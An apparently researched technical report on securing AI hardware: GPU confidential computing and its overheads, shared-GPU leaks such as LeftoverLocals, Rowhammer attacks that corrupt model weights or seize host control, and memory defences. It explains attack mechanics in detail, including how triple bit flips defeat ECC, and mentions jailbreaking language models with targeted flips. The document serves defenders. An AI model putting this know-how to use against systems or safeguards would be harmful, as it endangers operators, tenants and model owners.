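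One experiment tested the firewall around the GPU's control registers, the small stores that hold its settings and status. The researchers read the entire 16-megabyte window through which a host reaches these registers, taking about 4.2 million readings on each of two H100s, one in normal mode and the other in confidential mode. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the readings were zero. Another 1,042 returned real values, and no public document explains what those registers hold or why they stay visible.

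The information around the data is more useful to an attacker. The driver sends commands to the GPU's control processor through queues in shared memory. It encrypts the body of each command but leaves the headers and a table of memory addresses readable. The table's first entry is its own address, so an attacker on the host can find the table by scanning memory for a page that begins with its own address. The attacker can then follow the queues and infer the type of longer commands from their length with high accuracy.

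Timing also leaks information. The researchers timed 4,394 transfers between the driver and the control processor over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so someone watching the queues could estimate how much data was moving. The researchers recommended encrypting the headers and either making the operations take constant time or adding random delays.

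The engine that wipes GPU memory can decrypt but not encrypt, so its completion signals travel unprotected and an attacker on the host could alter them. The researchers who found this described it as a possible risk and did not demonstrate an attack.

None of these weaknesses gave the researchers a model's weights or a user's prompt. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the system secures bulk data but not always the context around it. That is fairly reassuring for a company worried mainly about theft of the weights, but less so for a user who wants to hide when or how heavily they use a model.

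The result is also limited to what the researchers could observe. They could not determine how the GPU's security engine gets its firmware. NVIDIA's patents name that engine as the source of the attestation report, but a company presentation names a different engine. The part of CUDA that launches computations is closed-source, so the researchers could only infer how the GPU protects the launch commands. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

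### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

NVIDIA has extended the protected area with each generation of its data-centre GPUs.

| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest protected group | 8 GPUs, all given to one tenant | 8 GPUs, or smaller groups for separate tenants | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs |
| CPU to GPU | Encrypted through a staging buffer | The same, or direct encrypted access on compatible systems | Encrypted |
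| GPU to GPU | Not encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Access barriers | Access barriers | "Protected", method not stated |

On Hopper, the basic mode gives a virtual machine one GPU. For larger models, NVIDIA added a Protected PCIe mode, which assigns all eight GPUs in a server to one virtual machine and leaves the traffic between them unencrypted. No other tenant shares those GPUs, but someone who tapped the links or switches could read the traffic.

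Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic, so several tenants can share a server. On a B300 machine, Yin and Wang found that the operator could create groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. They ran two confidential tenants at once with two GPUs each, and each tenant saw only its own pair.

NVIDIA describes the whole Rubin rack as a single security domain, and VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every bus. Encrypting data on the buses is separate from encrypting data stored in HBM, which neither source claims the rack does.

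NVIDIA now also offers this protection without virtual machines. *英伟达扩展机密计算服务* (Jiemian News, 2026) reports that it launched Confidential Bare Metal on 21 October 2026. The service lets developers of leading models run them on dedicated servers owned by a cloud company. NVIDIA states that the model's owner operates and verifies the environment, while the cloud company remains outside the trusted boundary. This suits large AI developers, which usually want whole machines.

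### How IDE and TDISP remove the staging buffer

The staging buffer adds work to every transfer because software has to encrypt the data and copy it an extra time. PCI-SIG, the industry group that maintains PCIe, has specified a way to avoid this work.

Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) moves the encryption into the PCIe hardware. Circuits at each end of the link encrypt and authenticate packets, so someone with a probe on the wiring cannot read them or alter them without being detected.

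IDE alone does not settle whether a virtual machine should trust the device at the other end. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) handles that in several steps:

1. A trusted component on the CPU side uses SPDM to check the GPU's identity and firmware, and sets up the link's encryption keys.
2. The GPU locks its configuration, so the host can no longer change settings that affect security.
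3. The virtual machine examines the evidence and decides whether to accept the GPU.
4. If it accepts, the GPU marks its packets as trusted. The CPU's input-output memory management unit then lets those packets reach the virtual machine's private memory, and no other tenant's.

If someone changes the locked configuration, even after the key service has released the key, the GPU enters an error state and loses its access.

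With both protocols running, the GPU reads and writes private memory directly. Every part of the path must support this, including the CPU, the GPU, their firmware and drivers, and any PCIe switch between them. Intel's CPU support is called TDX Connect, and AMD's is called SEV-TIO. Nertney and Mandakolathur listed direct access as an option for Blackwell in August 2025, but Asad and Grunseid wrote in June 2026 that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for the system they tested. The performance measurements below all come from systems that use, or appear to use, staging buffers.

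Large AI systems often let a network card read GPU memory directly, which speeds up transfers between machines. Confidential mode blocks this direct access, so data has to pass through the CPU at both ends. If the network card also supported TDISP, it could join the trusted area and read GPU memory directly again.

In December 2025 PCI-SIG disclosed three weaknesses in the IDE specification that could lead a receiver to accept stale or wrongly ordered data. An attacker would need physical or low-level access to the link to exploit them, and their severity ratings were low.

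### Links between accelerators

When a model is too large for one GPU, the GPUs running it must exchange intermediate results many times for each word the model produces. These results can reveal a user's prompt, so an unencrypted link between GPUs weakens the protection that each GPU provides.

Blackwell GPUs encrypt the traffic between them, but software on the host, called Fabric Manager, still sets up the switches that connect them. Yin and Wang point out that a tenant can verify its virtual machine and its GPUs but not Fabric Manager or the routing tables it has loaded. Encryption should limit the damage, since a GPU without the right keys could not read misrouted traffic, but the tenant still has to trust the host to route its traffic correctly.

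Accelerators from other companies need equivalent protection for their own links. VentureBeat contrasts NVIDIA's integrated design with AMD's Helios rack, which relies on open standards, including Ultra Accelerator Link (UALink). Encryption and authentication are optional in the first UALink specification, published in April 2025, so a buyer would have to check that a particular product implements them.

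### What other makers offer

In early 2026 elsiejang1 found that only NVIDIA's GPUs appeared to offer confidential computing on the accelerator itself.

AMD's Instinct GPUs can connect to a confidential virtual machine through SEV-TIO and TDISP. According to elsiejang1, the GPU has no protected environment of its own, so security depends on the CPU and its link to the GPU.

Google's seventh-generation TPU has a root of trust, secure boot and protected debugging. A Google representative confirmed at a workshop in October 2025 that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing.

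Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips rely on Nitro, the company's system for isolating customers from one another and from Amazon's staff. Nitro can also attest the software on a server before anyone decrypts a model's weights.

The survey's test for the Google and Amazon chips, whether they encrypt their memory, is odd because NVIDIA's GPUs don't encrypt theirs either. The more important difference is that NVIDIA's GPUs combine a protected memory region, an encrypted path into it and a signed report that both are active. The survey is also most of a year old, so newer chips may offer more.

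These differences matter because the largest AI developers use several kinds of chip. Anthropic, for example, runs its models on NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's accelerators. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so they can target the least protected machine.

### A simple model of the cost

A rough formula explains why some work loses almost nothing under confidential computing and other work loses a lot:

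total time = computing time + bytes moved ÷ bandwidth

Yin and Wang measured both parts on a B300. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a model's arithmetic, ran at 99.8% of its normal speed. Copying from the CPU to the GPU fell from 55.5 to 11.3 gigabytes per second. Confidential mode therefore leaves the first term almost unchanged and makes the second about five times as large. For a job with 100 milliseconds of computing, the formula gives:

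| Data moved | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MB | 100.0 ms | 100.1 ms | 0.1% |
| 100 MB | 102 ms | 109 ms | 7% |
| 1 GB | 118 ms | 189 ms | 60% |
| 10 GB | 280 ms | 985 ms | 250% |

Generating text is close to the top row. A language model produces text in short pieces called tokens, and its weights stay in GPU memory throughout. When a GPU serves 128 users at once, each step sends back about 512 bytes of chosen tokens. Sending them at 12 gigabytes per second takes 0.04 microseconds, while the step itself takes about 20 milliseconds.

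By contrast, confidential mode makes loading the model much slower. The weights of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, take up 59 gibibytes. By the formula, copying them takes 1.1 seconds normally and 5.6 seconds in confidential mode. The copying happens only when the model starts, so the delay matters mainly to operators who switch models often.

Under this formula, a faster GPU can increase the relative loss because it shortens the computing time but not the transfer time. Yin and Wang found that, with the same software and workload, the loss was about 10% on an RTX PRO 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300.

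### Why small operations cost more than the formula predicts

A loss of 26% is far more than a few hundred bytes per step should cause. The formula leaves out a fixed cost for each exchange between the CPU and the GPU, however small:

total time = computing time + bytes moved ÷ bandwidth + number of exchanges × fixed cost

Asad and Grunseid measured how long it takes to launch a piece of work on a B200. Each launch took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, about 12 more. When they ran the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B with eight requests at once, each step needed about 185 launches, which should add 2.2 milliseconds. The measured increase was 2.28 milliseconds on a step that normally took 4.51, and throughput fell by a third.

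Yin and Wang found a different cause for the slowdown on the B300. In their profile, 1,138 small copies from the CPU to the GPU accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost, and they ruled out launches. The teams used different GPUs, models and software, so each may be right about its own system. Both teams agree that the slowdown comes from the number of exchanges, and that faster encryption would help little.

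Software can remove much of the slowdown from confidential mode. NVIDIA's CUDA graphs, for example, bundle many kernel launches into one. In Asad and Grunseid's synthetic test, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long without CUDA graphs and 1.04 times as long with them.

AI software normally copies data while the GPU computes, so that neither has to wait. This overlap can reduce throughput in confidential mode, where the copies block the program that starts them. On a B300 running Qwen3.6-27B, switching off the overlap raised confidential-mode throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 without protection.

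Overlap also explains a case in which the basic formula greatly underestimates the delay. To continue a long conversation, a server may reload the KV cache (the model's saved intermediate results) from main memory. By the formula, reloading 1.1 gibibytes should take 84 milliseconds longer in confidential mode. Yin and Wang found that the wait for the first token rose by 530 milliseconds, from 405 to 935. With overlap off, the wait fell to 413 milliseconds because the large transfer no longer competed with many small ones.

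### Measured overheads

In the table below, "requests" means requests served at the same time. The first two rows are the vendor's own figures, from NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

| Measured by | Hardware | Model and load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA (vendor) | HGX B300 | Qwen3.5-397B, 4–256 requests, 1,024 tokens in and out | 2.0–7.5% |
| NVIDIA (vendor) | HGX B300 | Same model, 4–256 requests, 8,192 tokens in, 1,024 out | 1.0–3.6% |
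| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests, 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200s | Same model and load | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Same model, 32 requests, 1,024 tokens in, 256 out | 14% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, 64 requests, standard software | 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, 1–32 requests, modified software | Under 1% |
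| Yin and Wang | 1 B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, 128 requests, default settings | 21% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Gemma-4-31B, 128 requests | 14% |

NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance in confidential mode. Only two of the fourteen settings in its own results reach that level, though the largest loss is just 7.5%. Its tests used recent changes to the serving software that reduce the slowdown, so an operator with an older version can expect losses closer to the larger ones in the table.

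The independent figures have limits too. Both teams work for companies, Confidential.ai and Phala, that have an interest in confidential computing. Most of Yin and Wang's results come from single runs, so a difference of a few points means little. The gap between 1% and 39% is too large to be noise, and most of it comes from software.

Encrypting the links between GPUs adds overhead that software cannot remove. On B200s, Asad and Grunseid found that encryption reduced NVLink bandwidth by 11 to 18% and made small writes between GPUs take about four times as long. The GPUs exchange the most data while processing a prompt, so requests with long prompts and short answers slow down the most. Splitting the model across four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss and kept 94% of the throughput.

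Training depends more on these links because the GPUs constantly combine their results. Asad and Grunseid found that training steps on eight B200s took 11% longer for a model of about 43 billion parameters and 13% longer for one of 41 billion. When the 41-billion-parameter model used FP8, a more compact number format, its steps took 24% longer. A 13% increase in machine time is a serious expense on a $100 million training run, but a 3% increase may be easy to justify for a service that handles medical records.

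### Tenants on the same GPU

All the confidential modes that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe assign whole GPUs to a virtual machine. Many customers need only part of a GPU, and cloud providers have two main ways to divide one.

With time-sharing, programs take turns using the whole chip. The GPU's memory management gives each program its own address space, so one program cannot directly read another's data. However, the programs use the same cores, caches and small internal memories in turn, so data left there by one program could leak to the next. They also compete for time, so a busy program can slow the others.

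Hardware partitioning divides the chip itself. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), introduced with the A100 in 2020, splits a GPU into as many as seven instances, each with its own cores and share of the cache and memory channels. AMD's MI300X supports up to eight partitions. A busy partition cannot use an idle one's cores, so some capacity is wasted.

Partitions on an accelerator still share some circuits. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues found that MIG instances on NVIDIA GPUs shared a buffer used for translating memory addresses. A program in one instance could send signals to a program in another by filling and emptying this buffer. Because this needs a cooperating program in each instance, an attacker could use it to smuggle data out of an instance they already control, but not to read the model weights in someone else's.

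An attacker may also target the software that gives programs access to the GPU. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which lets containers (isolated packages of software) use GPUs. A malicious container could exploit the flaw to take control of the host with three lines in a configuration file. On a server whose tenants are separated only by containers, this would expose every tenant, even if the hardware kept their shares of the GPU separate. A confidential virtual machine, by contrast, is designed to protect its contents even if the host is compromised.

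### LeftoverLocals

The best-known isolation failure on a shared GPU is LeftoverLocals, which the security company Trail of Bits disclosed in January 2024. It affected GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination Technologies.

A GPU's cores have a small, fast local memory where programs keep intermediate results. The affected GPUs did not clear this memory between programs, so an attacker could run a program that reserved local memory, read it without writing anything first, and saved whatever the previous program had left there. The attack took fewer than ten lines of code and required no privileges beyond the ability to run programs on the same GPU.

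Trail of Bits tested the attack against a language model with 7 billion parameters on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT. The attacking program recovered about 5.5 megabytes each time the model ran a piece of work on the GPU, or about 181 megabytes per question. The leaked data included the inputs to the model's last layer. Because the model's weights were public, the attacker could compute that layer's output and reconstruct the answer another user was receiving.

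In principle, the remedy is simply to clear the local memory before another program can use it, but the vendors' fixes were uneven. Apple corrected the flaw in its M3 and A17 chips, but some older devices were still vulnerable when Trail of Bits published its findings. Qualcomm and Imagination issued patches, though Qualcomm's covered only some devices. AMD announced an optional mode that clears the memory and stops programs from running side by side. AMD left the mode off by default, so administrators have to know about the problem and accept a loss of speed to use it.

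NVIDIA's GPUs were not affected. Trail of Bits suggested that this may be because researchers had found similar leaks on them years earlier.

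## How bit flips in memory corrupt models and break isolation

Rowhammer, a fault in memory chips, lets a program change data that it has no permission to write. The attacker repeatedly reads their own part of the memory until bits flip in nearby rows that belong to someone else. In an AI server, those rows may contain model weights or the tables that keep programs out of each other's memory.

### Why reading one row disturbs its neighbours

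Main memory and GPU memory are both dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The capacitors are arranged in rows, and to read any bit, the chip activates the whole row and copies it into a buffer. The charge leaks, so the memory controller, the circuit that sends commands to the memory, refreshes every row on a schedule. In GDDR6 graphics memory, it refreshes all the rows within 32 milliseconds.

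Each activation also slightly disturbs the charge in nearby rows, which the next refresh normally restores. If a program activates one row thousands of times before that refresh, the charge in a weak cell nearby can drift so far that the chip reads the opposite value. The refresh then writes the wrong value back at full strength.

Denser memory is more prone to bit flips because its capacitors hold less charge and its rows are closer together. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) list the lowest row activation counts at which researchers have seen a flip: 139,000 in DDR3, 10,000 in the newer DDR4 and 4,800 in LPDDR4, a low-power type. They measured about 12,300 in the GDDR6 memory of one GPU.

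Memory makers responded with target row refresh, a circuit in the memory chip that looks for rows accessed unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. Each maker keeps its design secret. The circuit can track only a limited number of rows, and researchers have repeatedly bypassed it. Hu, Brown and colleagues report in *GDDRHammer* that a 2020 attack called TRRespass flipped bits in roughly 30% of modern DDR4 modules.

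### What one flip does to a weight

Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. For ordinary values, the number is:

value = sign × 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction ÷ 1,024)

The weight 0.5 has an exponent of 14, or 01110 in binary, and a fraction of zero. The effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits:

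| Bit that flips | Sign, exponent, fraction | New value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 01110 0000000000 | 0.5 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0 01110 0000000001 | 0.50049 |
| Fourth fraction bit | 0 01110 0001000000 | 0.53125 |
| Sign | 1 01110 0000000000 | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 0 11110 0000000000 | 32,768 |

The last flip raises the exponent from 14 to 30, which multiplies the weight by 65,536. A model's basic step is to multiply inputs by weights and add up the results. With 1,000 inputs of 1 and weights of 0.5, the sum is 500. If the flip changes one of those weights to 32,768, the sum rises to about 33,000, nearly all of it from a single input. Later layers use that sum in their own calculations.

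Most weights in a trained model are between −2 and 2, and every weight in that range has a zero in the top exponent bit. Flips from 0 to 1 are therefore the harmful ones, and they are also the more common ones on the GPUs that researchers have tested. Hu and colleagues counted 379 flips on one card, of which 347 were from 0 to 1.

The damage from a bit flip depends on the number format. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38. In an 8-bit integer format, which has 256 possible values, one flip can move a weight by at most 128 steps.

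### GPUHammer: one flip, and a model reduced to guessing

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, at the University of Toronto, were the first to flip bits in the memory of a discrete graphics card. They used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory that cloud companies also rent out. With error correction off, they searched four memory banks, which are sections of a memory chip, for about 30 hours each and found eight flips. The attacker needed only permission to run ordinary programs on a GPU that the attacker and victim took turns using.

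The team used four of these flips against five image-recognition models with 16-bit weights. Two of the flips hit the top exponent bit, and either one alone cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to below 0.1%. The other four models fell to between 0.04% and 0.12%. Random guessing would score 0.1%, because the test had 1,000 categories. The other two flips hit fraction bits and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

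These figures are the worst result from 50 tries per model, with the flip hitting a different weight each time. The average model had lost over 99% of its accuracy after only eight tries.

An operator would soon notice a model that had stopped working. Damage that is harder to notice requires more bit flips and more precise targeting. *PrisonBreak* (Coalson et al., 2025) describes jailbreaking language models with at most 25 targeted flips.

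A hash check at loading time would miss either kind of damage, as it would have missed Eclypsium's altered weights. NVIDIA's confidential mode authenticates data on its way to the GPU but not data already in GPU memory.

The team told NVIDIA about the attack in January 2025. In July the company advised customers to turn on system-level error correction, which the researchers had found stopped it. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that the advice covered workstation and data-centre products from Volta to Blackwell.

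### GeForge and GPUBreach: control of the page tables

Three attacks published in 2026 used bit flips to break the isolation between programs. A GPU keeps programs apart with page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations in memory. A program can reach only the locations in its own table. NVIDIA GPUs store these tables in the same memory as users' data, so a flip can change where an entry points. If the entry now points to another page table, the attacker can rewrite that table and reach any location in GPU memory.

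The damage can spread to the host because a GPU, like other PCIe devices, can read and write main memory unless the input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) blocks it.

Wan, in *GeForge*, reported bit flips on two cards with GDDR6 memory, the consumer RTX 3060 and the A6000. The attack corrupts the page directory, the level above the page tables, according to Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system*. A single suitable flip let an unprivileged program access all GPU memory and the host's memory, and then gain root, the highest level of control over the operating system.

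Hu and colleagues' attack, GDDRHammer, reached the host's memory in 63 seconds on average. Both attacks work only if the IOMMU is off. Schneier notes in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that the BIOS leaves it off by default, so many owners may be exposed without having changed any settings.

Hu and colleagues also ran the only broad survey. They found bit flips in 16 of 17 A6000 cards, at rates from 233 to 4,051 per gigabyte. Testing one card is therefore a poor way to predict the flip rate of another, even of the same model. Eight cards from the newer Ada generation had no flips.

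In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) showed that an active IOMMU does not always protect the host. They also started from an unprivileged program on an A6000 with error correction off. The GPU must be able to write to some of the driver's data in main memory, and the driver trusts that data. The team corrupted it and gained root on the host without breaking the IOMMU's rules.

GPUBreach also used Rowhammer to steal data. With control of the page tables, the team copied a language model's weights from GPU memory and took secret keys from an NVIDIA cryptography library while another program was using it. They also changed one branch instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library, which cut model accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. Because the weights were unchanged, checking them alone would not reveal the tampering.

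The team reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA in November 2025, and the company replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice. Google paid a bounty of $600. NVIDIA still mainly advised turning on error correction, which stopped all of these attacks. But many cards run without it, and the team found two cloud providers that left it off by default on the A6000 and A4000.

### How error correction works, and how three flips escape

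An error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra bits from which the hardware can detect and repair a limited number of flips. The usual kind repairs one flipped bit in each protected block and detects two. A toy version stores every bit four times, so that 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111:

| Stored | Flips | Read back | What the hardware does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 1 | 0001 | Restores 0000, the closest valid pattern |
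| 0000 | 2 | 0011 | Reports an error, because 0000 and 1111 are equally close |
| 0000 | 3 | 0111 | "Restores" 1111 and records a successful repair |

Practical codes need far fewer extra bits, but they have the same limit. Any two valid patterns differ in at least four places, so three flips can leave the data one bit away from a different valid pattern. The hardware then flips the fourth bit itself, and the program continues with incorrect data.

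On GDDR6 cards, NVIDIA stores two bytes of error-correcting code for every 32 bytes of data. NVIDIA has not published the code's design, but in *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) inferred from its behaviour that each byte of code protects 16 bytes of data. Fully protecting 16 bytes requires nine check bits, and a byte has only eight, so the real scheme must differ in some detail.

This ECC is "system-level" because the GPU's memory controller does the checking. GPUHammer reports that, on the A6000, it reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12%, slowed AI workloads by 3–10%, and took up about 6% of the memory. Newer memory types also have on-die ECC, which works inside the memory chip. TechSpot reports that Hopper and Blackwell cards that support on-die ECC turn it on automatically. On-die ECC can also hide single flips that would have given the operator an early sign of an attack.

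### GPUThor: root access with error correction on

The earlier attacks produced too few flips for two or three to fall in the same protected block. The Toronto group removed that limit with GPUThor, which it presented in November 2026. The group tested four workstation cards with GDDR6, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. With ECC off, it counted between 72,768 and 377,552 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. Across four banks on each card, 387 blocks had two flips, and two blocks, both on the A5000, had three.

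The researchers could turn ECC on only for the A6000, because they rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that did not offer the option. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes root access on all four cards with ECC on, but the researchers demonstrated this only on the A6000.

On that A6000, the attack caused 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't repair, about one an hour. Each one stopped every program on the GPU and forced a reset. Other researchers have measured a recovery time of about 18 minutes in the cloud, so an attacker could keep the machine down for 5.5 hours a day. The card also marks itself as defective after nine such errors in one bank, and the attack reached that number in less than 18 hours. A dishonest customer could use this to claim a free replacement.

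The attack also caused one silent error, in which three bits flipped and the hardware wrongly "corrected" a fourth. This error let an unprivileged program gain root on the host even with both ECC and the IOMMU on. Detected errors can also be dangerous, because the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after it detects one. With the IOMMU off, 26 of the 94 were suitable for taking over the host in that time. Preparation took four days, and the final stage took less than two minutes.

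The result against both defences therefore depends on a single triple flip on one card, but the four banks hold only about a hundredth of the card's memory, so the rest probably contains more such flips.

The following table compares the attacks on the A6000:

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte | Works with ECC on | Takes over the host with the IOMMU on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | No | Not attempted |
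| GeForge | 18 | No | No |
| GPUBreach | 45 | No | Yes |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | No | No |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Yes | Yes, with a silent error |

The group reported GPUThor to NVIDIA and the large cloud companies in April 2026, and NVIDIA published new guidance in August. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, summarised the guidance for its members. NVIDIA now treats ECC as one layer of defence and recommends using it with an active IOMMU, watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, reviewing who shares each GPU, and choosing data-centre products where security matters more. A driver update alone does not fix the problem. The researchers planned to release their code on 15 November, so operators should assume that attackers have it.

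### What researchers have shown on data-centre GPUs

No team has published a successful Rowhammer attack on a GPU with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), such as the B200. GPUHammer found no flips on an A100, which has HBM2e, and GPUThor found none on an A30, which has HBM2. GPUThor also found none on three data-centre cards with GDDR6 (the A10, L4 and L40), so memory type alone does not determine whether a card is vulnerable.

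This evidence is weaker than it looks. Researchers using laboratory equipment have flipped bits in HBM2 chips after about 20,000 activations, so the memory is not immune. The GPU attacks succeeded only after their developers had studied the defences in one kind of GDDR6, and getting past the defences in HBM may take different methods. On-die ECC could also have hidden single-bit flips on the A100. The GPUHammer team also notes in its FAQ that GPU memory is soldered to the board, which makes it hard to test many chips.

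None of these papers reports tests on the H100, the B200 or other accelerators with newer HBM. GPUThor warns that the A100 and its successors still use ECC that repairs one flip and detects two. These GPUs can confine a detected error to the program that caused it, which limits crashes, but a triple flip that ECC fails to detect would not be confined. The warning applies only if someone finds a way to flip bits in these GPUs' memory.

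### Refresh management and per-row counting

ECC deals with bit flips after they happen, while two defences from JEDEC, the trade body that writes the standards for memory chips, try to prevent them.

Refresh management (RFM) divides the work between the memory controller and the memory chip. The controller counts the activations in each bank. At a first threshold, it can send a command that gives the chip extra time to refresh rows at risk. At a second, higher threshold, the bank can receive no more activations until a refresh lowers the count. Because the count covers a whole bank, it doesn't show which row an attacker is using. The chip has to identify that row with its own method, which the manufacturer usually keeps secret.

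Per-row activation counting, or PRAC, gives every row its own activation counter. When a count gets too high, the chip alerts the controller, which pauses traffic while the chip refreshes the neighbouring rows. Because the chip counts every row, an attacker can't overload a short list of tracked rows. Updating a counter at each activation makes access slightly slower.

| Defence | JEDEC standards that include it | Is it mandatory? | Left to vendors |
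|---|---|---|---|
| On-die ECC | DDR5, HBM3, GDDR7 | Yes in DDR5 | Details of the code |
| Refresh management | DDR5, GDDR6, HBM3, LPDDR4, LPDDR5 | In DDR5, each chip indicates whether it needs it | Thresholds, and which rows to refresh |
| Per-row activation counting | DDR5 (since April 2024), LPDDR6 | Optional in DDR5 | Alert threshold, and which rows to refresh |
| Target row refresh | No common design | No | Nearly everything |

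For the other standards in the table, the research papers describe these features but do not establish whether chip makers must include them. HBM4, which JEDEC published in 2025, has more precise refresh management, in which the controller can specify the row whose neighbours the chip should refresh.

A feature in a standard may also go unused. Hu and colleagues cite research showing that the memory controllers in CPUs with DDR5 did not use refresh management. In mid-2025 the GPUHammer team knew of no commercial system that used either refresh management or per-row counting. *Not so Refreshing* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports delays consistent with refresh management on several of NVIDIA's GeForce cards, so practice appears to vary by product. A buyer would need to check both that the memory supports the feature and that the controller uses it.

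### When the defence leaks

Nazaraliyev and colleagues studied those delays because they reveal information. Programs that share a GPU can have data in the same bank, and the bank has one activation count for all of them, so one program's activity can trigger a pause that another program can detect.

The team tested four GeForce cards with a spying program that had no special privileges. The program could identify which application another user was running from the pauses alone, scoring up to 95% on a measure that penalises both missed and false identifications. It could also tell which 3D object someone was rendering, scoring up to 98%. On a Jetson AGX Orin, an NVIDIA module whose CPU and GPU share LPDDR5 memory, a program on the GPU could recognise websites and videos open on the CPU.

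Two cooperating programs could also use the pauses to pass messages at more than 50 kilobytes per second through each bank. At that rate, copying a terabyte of weights through one bank would take most of a year, but a cryptographic key would take a fraction of a second. An attacker could also trigger pauses to slow other programs down, by a factor of 4.8 on average.

The identification attacks reveal what kind of work a neighbouring tenant is doing, but not its data. For most operators that leak is a smaller problem than corrupted weights or a compromised host, so refresh management is still worth keeping, with tenants held in separate memory banks to limit the leak. Per-row counting also pauses memory traffic, so it carries a similar risk.

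### Choosing protections

| Protection | Cost | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-level ECC | About 6% of memory and 3–10% of speed on an A6000 | Single flips, and so every GPU attack before GPUThor | Triple flips, and crashes from double flips |
| IOMMU | A setting, though it can slow traffic between GPUs on some servers | Direct access from the GPU to most of the host's memory | Data in GPU memory, and driver data the GPU may write |
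| Separate GPUs or memory partitions for each tenant | Idle capacity | Tampering with another tenant's data | Hostile code on the tenant's own machine |
| Monitoring of memory errors | Staff time | Attacks that cause many errors | Silent errors |
| Repeated checks of the weights | Some computing time | Changed weights | Changed program code or page tables |
| Refresh management | Pauses in memory access | Many flips, before they happen | Rows that the chip fails to identify |
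| Per-row activation counting | New memory, slightly slower access | Rows that simpler trackers miss | Flips from other causes |
| ECC that repairs several flips | New hardware, more memory and bandwidth | Most multiple flips | Flips beyond its limit |

ECC and the IOMMU are available on most machines now, and they work better together. With ECC on, an attacker needs a rare combination of flips. With the IOMMU on as well, the GPUThor attack could take over the host only with the one silent error found, not with the 26 usable detected errors.

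Separating tenants protects against attacks by one tenant on another. GPUHammer argues that confidential computing, which assigns whole GPUs, and NVIDIA's hardware partitions should keep two tenants' data out of the same memory bank, though it tested neither. Separation doesn't help a company that runs untrusted code on its own GPU, such as a program that came with a downloaded model, because that code can attack the host without any other tenant present.

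Monitoring takes few resources, but it can miss corruption. A sudden rise in corrected errors is a strong sign of an attack. However, GPUThor found that NVIDIA's corrected-error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and the hardware records a silent triple bit flip as an ordinary correction. Operators should therefore investigate the first unusual rise instead of waiting for a crash.

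Per-row counting and stronger ECC need new chips, so they cannot protect cards already in service. The owner of an A6000 can turn on ECC and the IOMMU, limit who runs code on the card, and keep the most valuable weights on other machines.

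## What physical access and side channels reveal

Rowhammer needs only a program running on the victim's machine. Someone who can open the case can also attach a device to the wires between the processor and its memory, or measure the information that leaks through a working chip's timing, power use or electromagnetic emissions. Such devices have extracted attestation keys from recent servers for under $1,000. Emissions have so far revealed the weights only of small models on small devices.

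### What the memory bus gives away

A server's main memory is on modules plugged into the motherboard, so everything that moves between the CPU and the memory crosses exposed contacts. An attacker can insert an interposer, a small circuit board, between a module and its slot. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020), Lee, Jung and colleagues showed that memory addresses travel unencrypted, so an observer can follow which parts of memory a protected program uses. The equipment for this was thought to cost about $170,000.

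The CPU does encrypt the data. Current server processors mix the memory address into the calculation:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

Nothing in this formula changes between one write and the next. In a toy version, a program writes four values:

| Write | Address | Value | Ciphertext on the bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 83 |
| 2 | 20 | 1 | 47 |
| 3 | 20 | 0 | 83 |
| 4 | 21 | 0 | 15 |

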